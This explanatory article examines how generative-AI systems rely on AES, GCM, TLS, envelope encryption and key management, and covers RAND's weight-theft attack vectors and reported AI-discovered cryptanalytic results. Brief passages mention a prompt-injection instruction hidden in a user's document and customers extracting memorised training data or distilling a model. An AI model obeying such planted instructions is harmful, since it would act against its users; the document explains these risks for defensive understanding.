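# Does the security of generative AI depend on standard cryptography and information-security practice, such as AES encryption?

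## What needs protecting in a generative AI system, and what can encryption do?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or computer code on request. Most people use them through a hosted chatbot. The model runs on the provider's computers in a data centre, and the user's phone or laptop only sends the request and displays the reply. Like an online bank, such a service has files on disks, traffic on networks and staff with passwords, and its operators defend it with many of the same tools. One is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher, or method of scrambling data, that the US government adopted in 2001.

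The security of a generative AI system depends on standard cryptography and ordinary security practice, which protect its files, traffic and keys. They do not control what the model reveals, or what an attacker can make it do, while it runs on decrypted data for authorized users.

### One request, from the phone to the model and back

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a medical letter. The app connects to the provider using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. TLS encrypts the question and the letter, which together form the prompt, so someone running a café's wi-fi network can't read them. One of the provider's servers decrypts the prompt, checks the user's account and passes the prompt to a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models.

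Software on that machine cuts the prompt into tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word, and turns each one into numbers. The GPU combines these with the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers gives meaningless results, so the processor needs both the prompt and the weights in decrypted form. The reply travels back to the phone under TLS, and many services store a copy in a database so that the user can reopen the conversation later.

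Users of a generative AI system never see several of the things it needs to produce an answer, including the training data, the source code and the keys that give access to the rest.

| Asset | Where it lies | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage, research machines, memory of the machines that answer requests | The model itself, free of the provider's limits and monitoring |
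| Training data | Storage and data suppliers | Private or licensed material, or a chance to plant false examples |
| Prompts and answers | User's device, network, server memory | Whatever the user typed or attached |
| Stored conversations | Databases, logs, backups | The same for many users at once, sometimes going back years |
| Keys and passwords | Key stores and, through carelessness, code and chat messages | Everything they unlock |
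| Source code and know-how | Code repositories, documents, people's heads | Methods that took years of research |

Developers worry most about the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. They still have to work out the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and pay for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The defender's one natural advantage is that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice than a stolen password.

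Training data is harder to protect, since developers often scrape it from public websites or buy it from brokers who also sell it to others. Know-how is harder still to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival can pick up such an improvement from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Encryption can't protect what an employee remembers, so the paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the secret that their job requires.

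### At rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers sort data by what is happening to it, because the threats differ. Data at rest is stored on a disk or backup tape, where a thief could take the drive or an intruder could copy the file. Encryption protects well against both, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Data in transit crosses a network and needs to be kept secret, but the two ends must also be able to tell whether anyone has altered it on the way, and the sender must know who is at the other end.

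Data in use is data held in a computer's memory while a processor works on it. Protecting it depends mostly on keeping unauthorized people and programs out, by separating one customer's work from another's, fixing software flaws quickly and restricting who can log in. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) counts the cloud company, its administrators and other customers on the same hardware among the possible attackers. It recommends confidential computing, which blocks even the machine's operator from a protected area of memory.

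One set of weights can pass through all three states in minutes, encrypted on the disk and on the network, then decrypted for the processor. RAND's scale of five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, reflects how mature the defences are. It places disk encryption and encrypted networks at level two, as ordinary good practice, and introduces confidential computing only at level four.

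### How AES works

AES is a symmetric cipher, which means the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for candidate designs in 1997 and chose one called Rijndael in 2000. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a cipher that turns a block of 128 bits, or 16 bytes, into another block of the same size. Each key selects a permutation, a one-to-one mapping of the 2^128 possible blocks onto themselves. Keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long.

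The cipher arranges the 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid and mixes in some key material. It then repeats a round of four steps, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the length of the key:

1. A substitution swaps each byte for another from a fixed table. The byte written 53 in hexadecimal always becomes ed.
2. A shift moves the second, third and fourth rows of the grid to the left by one, two and three places, with the bytes that fall off the left end reappearing on the right.
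3. A mixing step multiplies each column by a fixed matrix, so that every new byte depends on all four old bytes in its column. The last round leaves this step out.
4. The cipher combines the grid with a round key, a block that it has computed from the secret key. It does so by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

The substitution stops an attacker from treating the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solving for the key. The shifting and mixing spread the influence of each input bit across the block. Every step has an inverse, so someone with the key can run the procedure backwards.

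All of this is public, including the substitution table and the matrix. Secrecy depends entirely on the key, so anyone who finds it, for example in an engineer's carelessly kept notes, can decrypt the data immediately. Without the key, and assuming that no mathematical shortcut exists, an attacker would have to search about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. A billion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would take about eleven billion years to try them all.

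### What AES-GCM adds

On its own, AES encrypts a block of 16 bytes, and under one key the same block always produces the same result. If each block of a long file were encrypted separately, the output would therefore show where the file's contents repeat. Plain AES also cannot detect tampering, so altered encrypted data decrypts to something else without raising an error. For these reasons, engineers use AES inside a mode of operation, a method for applying it to longer data, and NIST requires an approved mode.

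Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specifies the mode called GCM. It starts from a nonce, a value that the system uses only once with a given key. AES encrypts a series of counter blocks built from that nonce, and GCM combines the results with the data:

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(counter_i)

Here P_i is a block of the original data, C_i is the encrypted block and K is the key. The recipient computes the same AES outputs and applies XOR again, which cancels them and leaves P_i. GCM also computes an authentication tag, a short checksum that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The tag covers the encrypted data and, optionally, an unencrypted label such as a file's version number. If the tag doesn't match on arrival, the decryption function returns an error instead of the data. This check detects both disk faults and deliberate changes to a set of weights.

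GCM's main weakness is nonce reuse. If a system uses the same nonce for two messages under the same key, the AES outputs are identical, and anyone who intercepts both ciphertexts can XOR them to cancel those outputs: C_i ⊕ C′_i = P_i ⊕ P′_i. A person who knows or guesses one message can then read the other. Dworkin warns that a repeated nonce "may compromise the security assurance almost entirely". GCM can also encrypt only about 64 gigabytes per run, so a terabyte of weights must be split into pieces, each with its own nonce and tag.

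### How a phone and a server agree on a key

AES requires the phone and the provider to have the same key, but they have only an open network over which to arrange it. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by using pairs of keys, one public and one private.

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current procedure. It starts with a handshake, in which the phone lists the ciphers it supports and usually sends one half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the simplest version of that exchange, everyone knows a large prime p and a number g. The phone picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper who saw both messages would have to work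 out a or b, and the scheme's security depends on how hard that is. Most connections use a variant with elliptic curves that works on the same principle.

An impostor could also run this exchange, so the server must prove its identity with a digital signature, which relies on a hash function. A hash function condenses a file or message of any length into a short value of fixed length, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same value. To sign data, a computer processes the data's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The server signs a hash of the handshake so far. It also sends a certificate, in which an organisation that the phone's software already trusts confirms that the public key belongs to that web address.

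Both sides then derive new symmetric keys from the shared secret, which completes the slower public-key work. TLS splits the traffic into records and protects each one separately. Unless an application's rules say otherwise, every TLS 1.3 program must support AES-GCM with a 128-bit key, although a connection may use ChaCha20-Poly1305 instead. Because the keys come from a new Diffie-Hellman exchange, someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's signing key still cannot read it.

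TLS ensures that only the two endpoints can read the data, and the provider is one of those endpoints. It leaves the length of each message visible unless an endpoint adds padding.

Outside TLS, hashes and signatures can also show whether a model file has been altered, though they don't keep it secret. Someone who downloads a model can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the published hash, but could not forge a valid signature without the developer's private key.

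### Keys, and the people who may use them

Encryption with a 256-bit key reduces the task of guarding terabytes of data to guarding 32 bytes. Large organisations guard their keys with a key management system, a service that stores keys, limits who may use them and logs each use. An application can use the service to decrypt something without holding the most important keys itself.

Somebody still has to decide which requests the service should grant. The rules for this are called access control, and they usually follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person and program only the permissions that the current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. OpenAI described its own arrangements in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, they include key management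 services for passwords and other secrets, researcher access that expires, and a rule that more than one person must approve changes to the infrastructure.

Experts disagree about how far to take least privilege. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters because the system will decrypt the weights for anyone who uses an authorized employee's password, including a thief.

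### Where encryption stops

Only people who have the key can read encrypted data. That is nearly all the protection an archive of old backups needs, since its owner rarely has to open it. The most valuable keys on the internet can be protected in a similar way. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of root certificate authorities, the organisations at the top of the certificate system, which can keep their keys permanently offline and split them among several holders.

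A commercial model's weights are, in OpenAI's words, "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". They are worth little unless customers can send requests to the machines that hold them, and researchers need them on other machines to develop the next model. An intruder might find the weights in readable form on any of these machines, however good the disk encryption is.

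Customers pose a different problem because they are authorised to use the system. The provider has to decrypt their prompts and send them answers they can read. If a model has memorised part of its training data and a subscriber finds the question that brings it out, the subscriber receives the passage over a secure TLS connection. A competitor might also collect thousands of answers this way to train an imitation. And if someone has hidden an instruction to the chatbot in that medical letter, AES-GCM will protect the instruction from alteration in transit along with the rest of the letter.

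## Is AES still safe to rely on, and is the cryptography around it?

AES is still safe to rely on. As of December 2026, nobody has published an attack that comes close to breaking the full cipher. The public-key methods that give both ends of a connection their AES key are less safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some that are used every day on the internet, and the US government is pressing organisations to replace them.

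### Trying every key

An attacker who could test 10^18 keys a second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try all 2^128 possible 128-bit keys. That is about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

Cryptographers measure other methods against this search. For example, a method offers 100 bits of security if breaking it takes as much computation as trying every key of an imaginary 100-bit AES (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*). Each additional bit doubles the work. AES-128 has lost very little security since 2001. The best attacks on the full cipher beat the search by only about two bits, according to Nasr and Carlini in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. That would cut 10^13 years to about 3 × 10^12.

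AES-128 runs 10 rounds and AES-256 runs 14. One or two rounds would be easy to undo, but each further round mixes the input and the key more thoroughly. The designers added several rounds as a safety margin beyond the point where they could find a working attack. Researchers measure this margin by attacking versions of the cipher with fewer rounds, and their attacks on AES-128 have reached seven rounds.

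A large quantum computer would need far fewer steps to find a key by brute force, because Grover's algorithm can find one item among N in about √N steps. A 128-bit key would take about 2^64 steps, or 18 seconds at 10^18 steps a second. A 256-bit key would take about 2^128 steps, which at that rate is again about 10^13 years, so many engineers prefer AES-256.

Valsorda (2026) argues in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that the preference for 256-bit keys oversimplifies Grover's algorithm. The algorithm's steps must run in sequence, so splitting a search among a hundred quantum computers would make it only ten times faster. Valsorda sets a limit of 2^64 sequential operations, roughly what present-day computers could perform in a decade. Within that limit, a search for a 128-bit key would need a quantum circuit of 2^106 operations. Valsorda also worries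 that demands for 256-bit keys will slow the more urgent replacement of public-key methods. The longer key is little burden where an operator controls both ends, since it adds only four rounds, but systems that use AES-128 do not need urgent replacement.

### What an AI model found in seven rounds

The latest progress against AES came from a language model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 28 July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to attack seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster than earlier attacks. Using the model cost roughly $100,000. The result does not affect the full cipher, and no software has to change because of it.

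The attack assumes that the attacker can choose inputs and see their encryptions under the secret key. It exploits a pattern that remains after four rounds of AES. If 256 inputs differ only in their first byte, the first bytes of their four-round outputs form a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 conceivable lists of this length, but four rounds can produce only a tiny fraction of them, because a few bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list.

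An attacker can therefore compute the possible lists in advance, without the key, and store them in a table. The attacker then guesses the few key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds and computes the list that guess produces. If that list is in the table, the guess is almost certainly right. Cryptographers call this a meet-in-the-middle attack.

In the version that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in 2013, the attacker had to try all 256 values of one key byte for every combination of the others. Claude found a way to leave that byte out, under the name "Möbius Bridge". It uses the algebra behind the AES substitution table, which replaces each byte with its inverse in a number system of 256 elements and then applies a fixed linear transformation and a constant. As Nasr and Carlini show, a value d from the stored table and the matching value g from the attacker's observations satisfy

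g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s

The key byte has dropped out. In its place is s, an unknown byte that is the same for the whole list. Combining two of these equations with XOR cancels the s at the end:

g₁ ⊕ g₂ = s² · (d₁⁻¹ ⊕ d₂⁻¹)

Dividing one such difference by another cancels s² as well. The attacker can then compute the same fingerprint from the table and from the observations, and compare the two results directly. The real fingerprint combines all 255 values in a list, because the table and the observations don't have them in the same order.

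Removing a 256-way guess saves a factor of 256, but in the first version of the idea, the extra work of computing the fingerprint cancelled the whole gain. Further optimisations reduce the estimated work of the attack from 2^99 AES encryptions to between 2^91.4 and 2^89.3, depending on the counting method.

None of this helps a real attacker, because the method still needs about 2^105 chosen inputs, all encrypted under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that sending that many 16-byte blocks at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Trying every key at 10^18 guesses a second would be faster. Nasr and Carlini accept that the data is the bottleneck and that the overall complexity has not improved. They also give a variant that needs less data but more memory, which lowers the largest of the three requirements from 2^99 to about 2^96.

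The model's first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied for it to find anything. Its operator replied, in a few short prompts, that the aim was a hard result worth publishing. The central idea of the attack appeared three days later, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it. They could not run an attack of this size, so they ran it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. They also tested it on full-size seven-round AES, supplying the two pieces of information that would take too much computation to find, and recovered all 50 planted keys.

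Academic cryptographers were working along similar lines. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to the field's preprint archive a day after Anthropic's announcement. They use a related property of the same inversion step to reduce the time and memory needed for the same 2013 attack, and they also see no threat to full AES. The improvement was probably within reach of existing methods.

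### Why cryptographers expect AES to hold

The designers of a symmetric cipher can combine many operations that have no structure in common, as long as someone with the key can reverse them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, calls the results "very messy and robust" and doubts that more hours of work by AI will break them. Public-key cryptography needs an operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without the private key. Mathematicians know only a handful of objects that provide this, and all of them have a neat structure that an attacker can reason about. Green thinks too few people have studied these objects to rule out better attacks.

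Cook (2026) makes the same distinction in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, quoting an old saying that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". AES has a high proportion of muddle.

*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) gives more detailed reasons. Modes of operation such as GCM are sound as long as the cipher inside them is. Nearly all attacks on the cipher are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which follows how a chosen difference between two inputs spreads through the cipher's rounds. Researchers have looked for such attacks for decades, mostly without success. Much of this work is experimental, and researchers often don't know why the statistical biases they find exist. Aumasson suggests that Claude Mythos Preview's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may matter more than the attack it did find.

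The Möbius Bridge supports this view. It exploits the tidiest component of AES, yet it removes only one byte from those an attacker must guess. Every other unknown byte passes through the column-mixing step, which blends four bytes and destroys the relation the trick relies on, so Nasr and Carlini conclude that it cannot eliminate a second byte.

Aumasson's claim that models are unlikely to discover new classes of attack is less certain, because it is a forecast about the models as well as the ciphers. Anthropic warns against assuming that models' capabilities will plateau at this level. A year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Anthropic also describes Claude's attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of inputs, while Claude's needs fewer than 2^30 inputs and finishes in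 under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack does not cover LEA's other 11 rounds, but it shows how much a single result can weaken a less-studied cipher.

Anthropic and academics from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin have since built CryptanalysisBench, which tests models on full and shortened versions of AES, the ChaCha cipher and many designs from NIST competitions. Anyone can use it to check whether a new model gets further than seven rounds.

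### Weaknesses in the public-key step

Aumasson also predicted in July that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. By December that looked doubtful for public-key methods, on which TLS depends to agree on an AES key and to check who is at the other end. Someone who breaks the key agreement obtains the AES key and has no need to attack AES. Four families of methods do most of this work:

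| Method | Main use | Underlying problem | Would a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Signatures and certificates | Factoring the product of two large primes | Yes |
| Elliptic curves, such as P-256, Curve25519 and P-384 | Key agreement and signatures | Finding how many times a known step along a curve was repeated | Yes |
| ML-KEM | Key agreement | Finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions | No practical method known |
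| ML-DSA | Signatures | Related lattice problems | No practical method known |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should also withstand quantum ones.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal version of Claude. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel that saw the papers in advance, found no new attack for ordinary computers. The panel estimated that the quantum attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the lowest security level, compared with 2^256 to try every AES-256 key. It warned that researchers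 will probably improve the attack and left open whether they could ever make it practical. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography now in use. The NSA was telling operators to adopt the lattice standards, even though the timing made it easy to connect its warning with the lattice papers.

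The NSA didn't name the weakened method. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers it from the algorithms the agency wants organisations to look for in their systems. These include all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521, so they include the 256-bit curves P-256 and Curve25519, which secure most connections that don't yet use ML-KEM. They don't include RSA, and the NSA accepts RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

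Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of this in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods.

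On 7 December the *New York Times* reported that the affected kind of cryptography is elliptic-curve cryptography. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced the finding in November. The weakness affects only a "weaker version" of the method, a description that would fit the 256-bit curves.

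Any estimate of how much weaker they are is a guess. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reports that no public paper describes the attack. Cook repeats, as speculation, a rumour that an N-bit curve now gives N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. A 256-bit curve would then offer about 85 bits instead of 128. At 10^18 trials a second, an 85-bit search takes about 15 months. Cook roughly estimates the cost at $10 million to $1 billion, which a government could afford but an ordinary criminal could not. P-384 would give 128 bits under the same rule, which would explain why the NSA still accepts it.

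Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has been more alarming about RSA. He says Cloudflare was briefed on the discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which he told people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Cook, however, has heard that nothing has changed for RSA. Prince may have meant only that RSA and elliptic curves need replacing, which is true in any case because of quantum computers.

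Secrecy gives defenders some time, though nobody knows how much. int08h cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using the company's models on problems that might break cryptography. Reuters reported that the NSA is considering wider restrictions on such research at AI companies. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement.

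### Decrypting recorded traffic later

An eavesdropper can record a connection now and break it years afterwards. The NSA calls this "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later", and in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), published in October, the agency gave it as a reason to migrate. Its December release, which Tsai reproduces, adds that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information". The method works even if AES is perfect:

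1. The eavesdropper stores the whole connection, including the handshake in which the phone and the server agreed on a key.
2. The handshake contains g^a and g^b, or their elliptic-curve equivalents, in readable form. Once a good enough attack exists, the eavesdropper computes the secret number a from g^a.
3. From a and g^b, the eavesdropper calculates the shared secret and derives the same AES keys as the phone and the server.
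4. AES then decrypts the recording in the normal way.

A longer AES key doesn't help, because the eavesdropper obtains the key whatever its length. Using fresh keys for each connection doesn't prevent the attack either, but it makes the attack more expensive. If each connection costs millions of dollars to break, an attacker has to choose targets carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether one large computation could unlock many connections.

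A company that copies a new model between data centres sends terabytes of encrypted weights over the network, possibly under a single key. Someone tapping the cable can record them without making a suspicious transfer, because the company itself is sending the data. The stolen weights lose value over time, since better models may have overtaken them before anyone can decrypt them, but a prompt that contains a medical letter could still embarrass its sender in thirty years.

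For stored conversations and weights, the risk depends on how each file's AES key is protected. If a storage system encrypts that key with another AES key, there is no public-key step to attack. Some software instead encrypts it with the recipient's public key and stores the result next to the file. Anyone who copies both can wait for a way to recover the AES key. Valsorda considers file encryption especially vulnerable to this kind of attack.

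### Combining old and new key exchange

The usual answer is a hybrid key exchange, which runs an older method and a post-quantum one together. The most widely available combination, X25519MLKEM768, pairs a Diffie-Hellman exchange on Curve25519 with ML-KEM. The phone sends its half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange and an ML-KEM public key. The server replies with its own half and uses the ML-KEM key to encrypt a random secret that only the phone can recover. Both sides then derive the AES keys from the Diffie-Hellman result and the ML-KEM secret. An eavesdropper who breaks the Diffie-Hellman exchange still lacks the ML-KEM secret, and so can't read a recorded connection unless ML-KEM is broken too.

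Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually in such a pair. A user's connection to a chatbot may therefore already have this protection, if both the browser and the provider support it. Links between a company's own servers need the same upgrade.

Engineers included the older method in case someone found a flaw in ML-KEM. If 256-bit curves have lost a third of their strength, the older method offers less protection against such a flaw than they thought, and security depends more on ML-KEM's lattice mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and using the highest security level that a system supports. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but now accepts them, which Valsorda reads as a sign of urgency.

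Signatures are harder to replace. An attacker who can forge them can impersonate the provider in a live connection, though not decrypt traffic recorded earlier, and a device stays vulnerable as long as it accepts any weak signing key. Valsorda recommends moving to ML-DSA where possible and to RSA with 3072-bit keys or P-384 elsewhere. The hardware used for confidential computing is further behind. Valsorda had heard of no progress on post-quantum keys for attestation, in which a chip signs a report to prove what software it is running.

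US national security agencies must buy quantum-resistant products starting 1 January 2027. Otto reports that an executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, with the most critical ones done earlier. Traffic protected by elliptic-curve cryptography and recorded before the change will remain open to attack.

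## How are stored and transferred model weights protected?

Developers encrypt stored weights with AES and keep the key somewhere else. Encryption takes minutes even for a very large model. Controlling what happens after an authorised machine decrypts the file is much harder, and most of the measures that security experts recommend for weights address that problem.

### Envelope encryption

Key management systems handle small secrets, not terabytes. The one sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, encrypts at most 4 kilobytes per request. Companies therefore use two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key, which stays inside the key management system, encrypts the data key. It works like this:

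1. A server asks the key management system for a data key. The system generates 32 random bytes and returns them in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
2. The server encrypts the weights with the readable data key, using AES-GCM.
3. The server erases the readable data key from its memory and stores the encrypted one next to the file.
4. When a machine needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the key management system. The system checks whether that machine's account may use the master key, and logs the request.
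5. If the account has permission, the system decrypts the data key and returns it, and the machine decrypts the weights.

A thief who copies the disk gets the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but can read neither. To supply a second data centre, the company can copy the large encrypted file unchanged, usually over TLS, and re-encrypt only the 32-byte data key under a master key at the new site. If the company destroys every master key that protects the data key, every copy of the file, including forgotten backups, becomes unreadable unless someone has kept an unencrypted copy of the data key.

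The short connection that carries the data key in step 5 needs post-quantum key exchange. Otherwise, an eavesdropper who records it along with the encrypted weights could recover the data key years later.

The log records that a machine obtained the data key, but not what the machine did with the weights afterwards.

### Encrypting a two-terabyte file

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10^12 bytes. AES-GCM numbers the blocks of each message with a 32-bit counter, so the standard that Dworkin wrote for NIST caps one encryption at 2^32 − 2 blocks of 16 bytes. That is 68.7 gigabytes, or almost exactly 64 GiB in the binary units that programmers often use. Dividing the file by this limit gives

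(2 × 10^12) / (68.7 × 10^9) ≈ 29.1

so the file needs at least 30 pieces, each with its own nonce and authentication tag. The piece's number can serve as the nonce. If every file has a fresh data key, no nonce then repeats under the same key. Numbering also protects the order of the pieces, because if someone swaps the seventh and eighth, neither tag will match. To detect a missing piece at the end, the software can include the total number of pieces in the unencrypted label that each tag covers.

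Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a top speed of about 13.9 gigabytes a second for AES-GCM with a 256-bit key on one core of an Intel server processor. At that speed, encrypting the example file takes 144 seconds. Ten cores working on separate pieces could finish in about 15 seconds if the disks were fast enough. The cost of this computing time is trivial compared with the tens of millions of dollars spent training such a model.

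Software often uses much smaller pieces. AWS's encryption library uses 4-kilobyte pieces by default, which would divide the example file into about 488 million pieces. Their 16-byte tags would add about 8 gigabytes, or 0.4 per cent, but the recipient could check each piece and use it immediately. With 30 large pieces, the recipient would have to process up to 64 GiB before it could check the tag.

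A master key may encrypt the data keys for many files, and software often picks a random nonce for each encryption. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) restates the limit of 2^32 encryptions per key, or about 4.3 billion, when nonces are random. A service that performed a million encryptions a second would reach this limit in 72 minutes. AWS avoids the limit by deriving a new AES key for each encryption from the master key and a random 128-bit number.

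NIST also warns that repeating a nonce can expose the secret value GCM uses to compute its tags, in addition to revealing information about the messages. An attacker who recovers that value could alter encrypted weights and forge a matching tag.

NIST is revising the standard. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) announces that the revision will drop tags shorter than 96 bits and proposes wGCM, a variant for a cipher with 256-bit blocks. wGCM's 64-bit block counter would allow the whole example file to be encrypted in one piece. NIST had not written a draft when it issued the call, so the 2007 limits remain in force.

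### How thieves could get around the encryption

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 attack vectors, or ways in which someone might steal weights or make progress towards stealing them. Its researchers drew on interviews with 32 experts and on records of real attacks, mostly against other kinds of computer system. They sorted the vectors into nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
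|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking an encryption scheme |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out weights from a model's answers |
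| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a key from a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee |

Only two of the 38 attack vectors target cryptographic methods themselves. One is finding a flaw in an encryption or authentication scheme, and the other is planting a weakness in a scheme before people adopt it. A related vector is stealing a secret on which a whole protocol depends, such as a certificate authority's private key.

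RAND expected that only a few capable states could break basic encryption schemes. Two years later, AI companies found weaknesses in public-key methods that the internet uses every day, so the number of capable attackers may grow. Replacing those methods would still leave nearly all of the other attack vectors open.

The attackers who breached LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords in encrypted form, got around the encryption by stealing an employee's password. They exploited a flaw in a media program on the employee's home computer, although a patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. They then installed software that recorded the employee's keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Envelope encryption is just as vulnerable to stolen passwords.

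RAND also asked its experts to score how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They rated eight vectors as beyond the three weakest classes but within reach of states. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about spying, physical intrusion and side channels, which leak information through effects such as power use or timing. The scores are rough averages of those opinions, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of risk.

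### What each security level adds

RAND's five security levels are cumulative, so each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption and keys | Other main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks, on a best-effort basis | Access controls and logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | 256-bit encryption, managed keys, no readable weights on public or unencrypted channels | Weights only on servers, tests by outsiders |
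| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights and keys | Few copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | A completely isolated network or specialised hardware |

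Ordinary encryption of stored and transferred weights is complete at level two. Level three requires protection against employees who already have permission to decrypt the weights, which a stronger cipher would not provide.

Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a protected area of the processor. With ordinary envelope encryption, the machine that loads the weights receives a readable data key, which an administrator of that machine may be able to copy. RAND's level four requires the key to be created inside the protected area and never leave it. Only approved code may run there, and it may release the model's answers but not the weights.

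At level five, developers would keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the models that serve customers. Those models would run on a device resembling a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that companies already use to store cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights and allow only inference and limited further training. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and judged level five impossible at the time.

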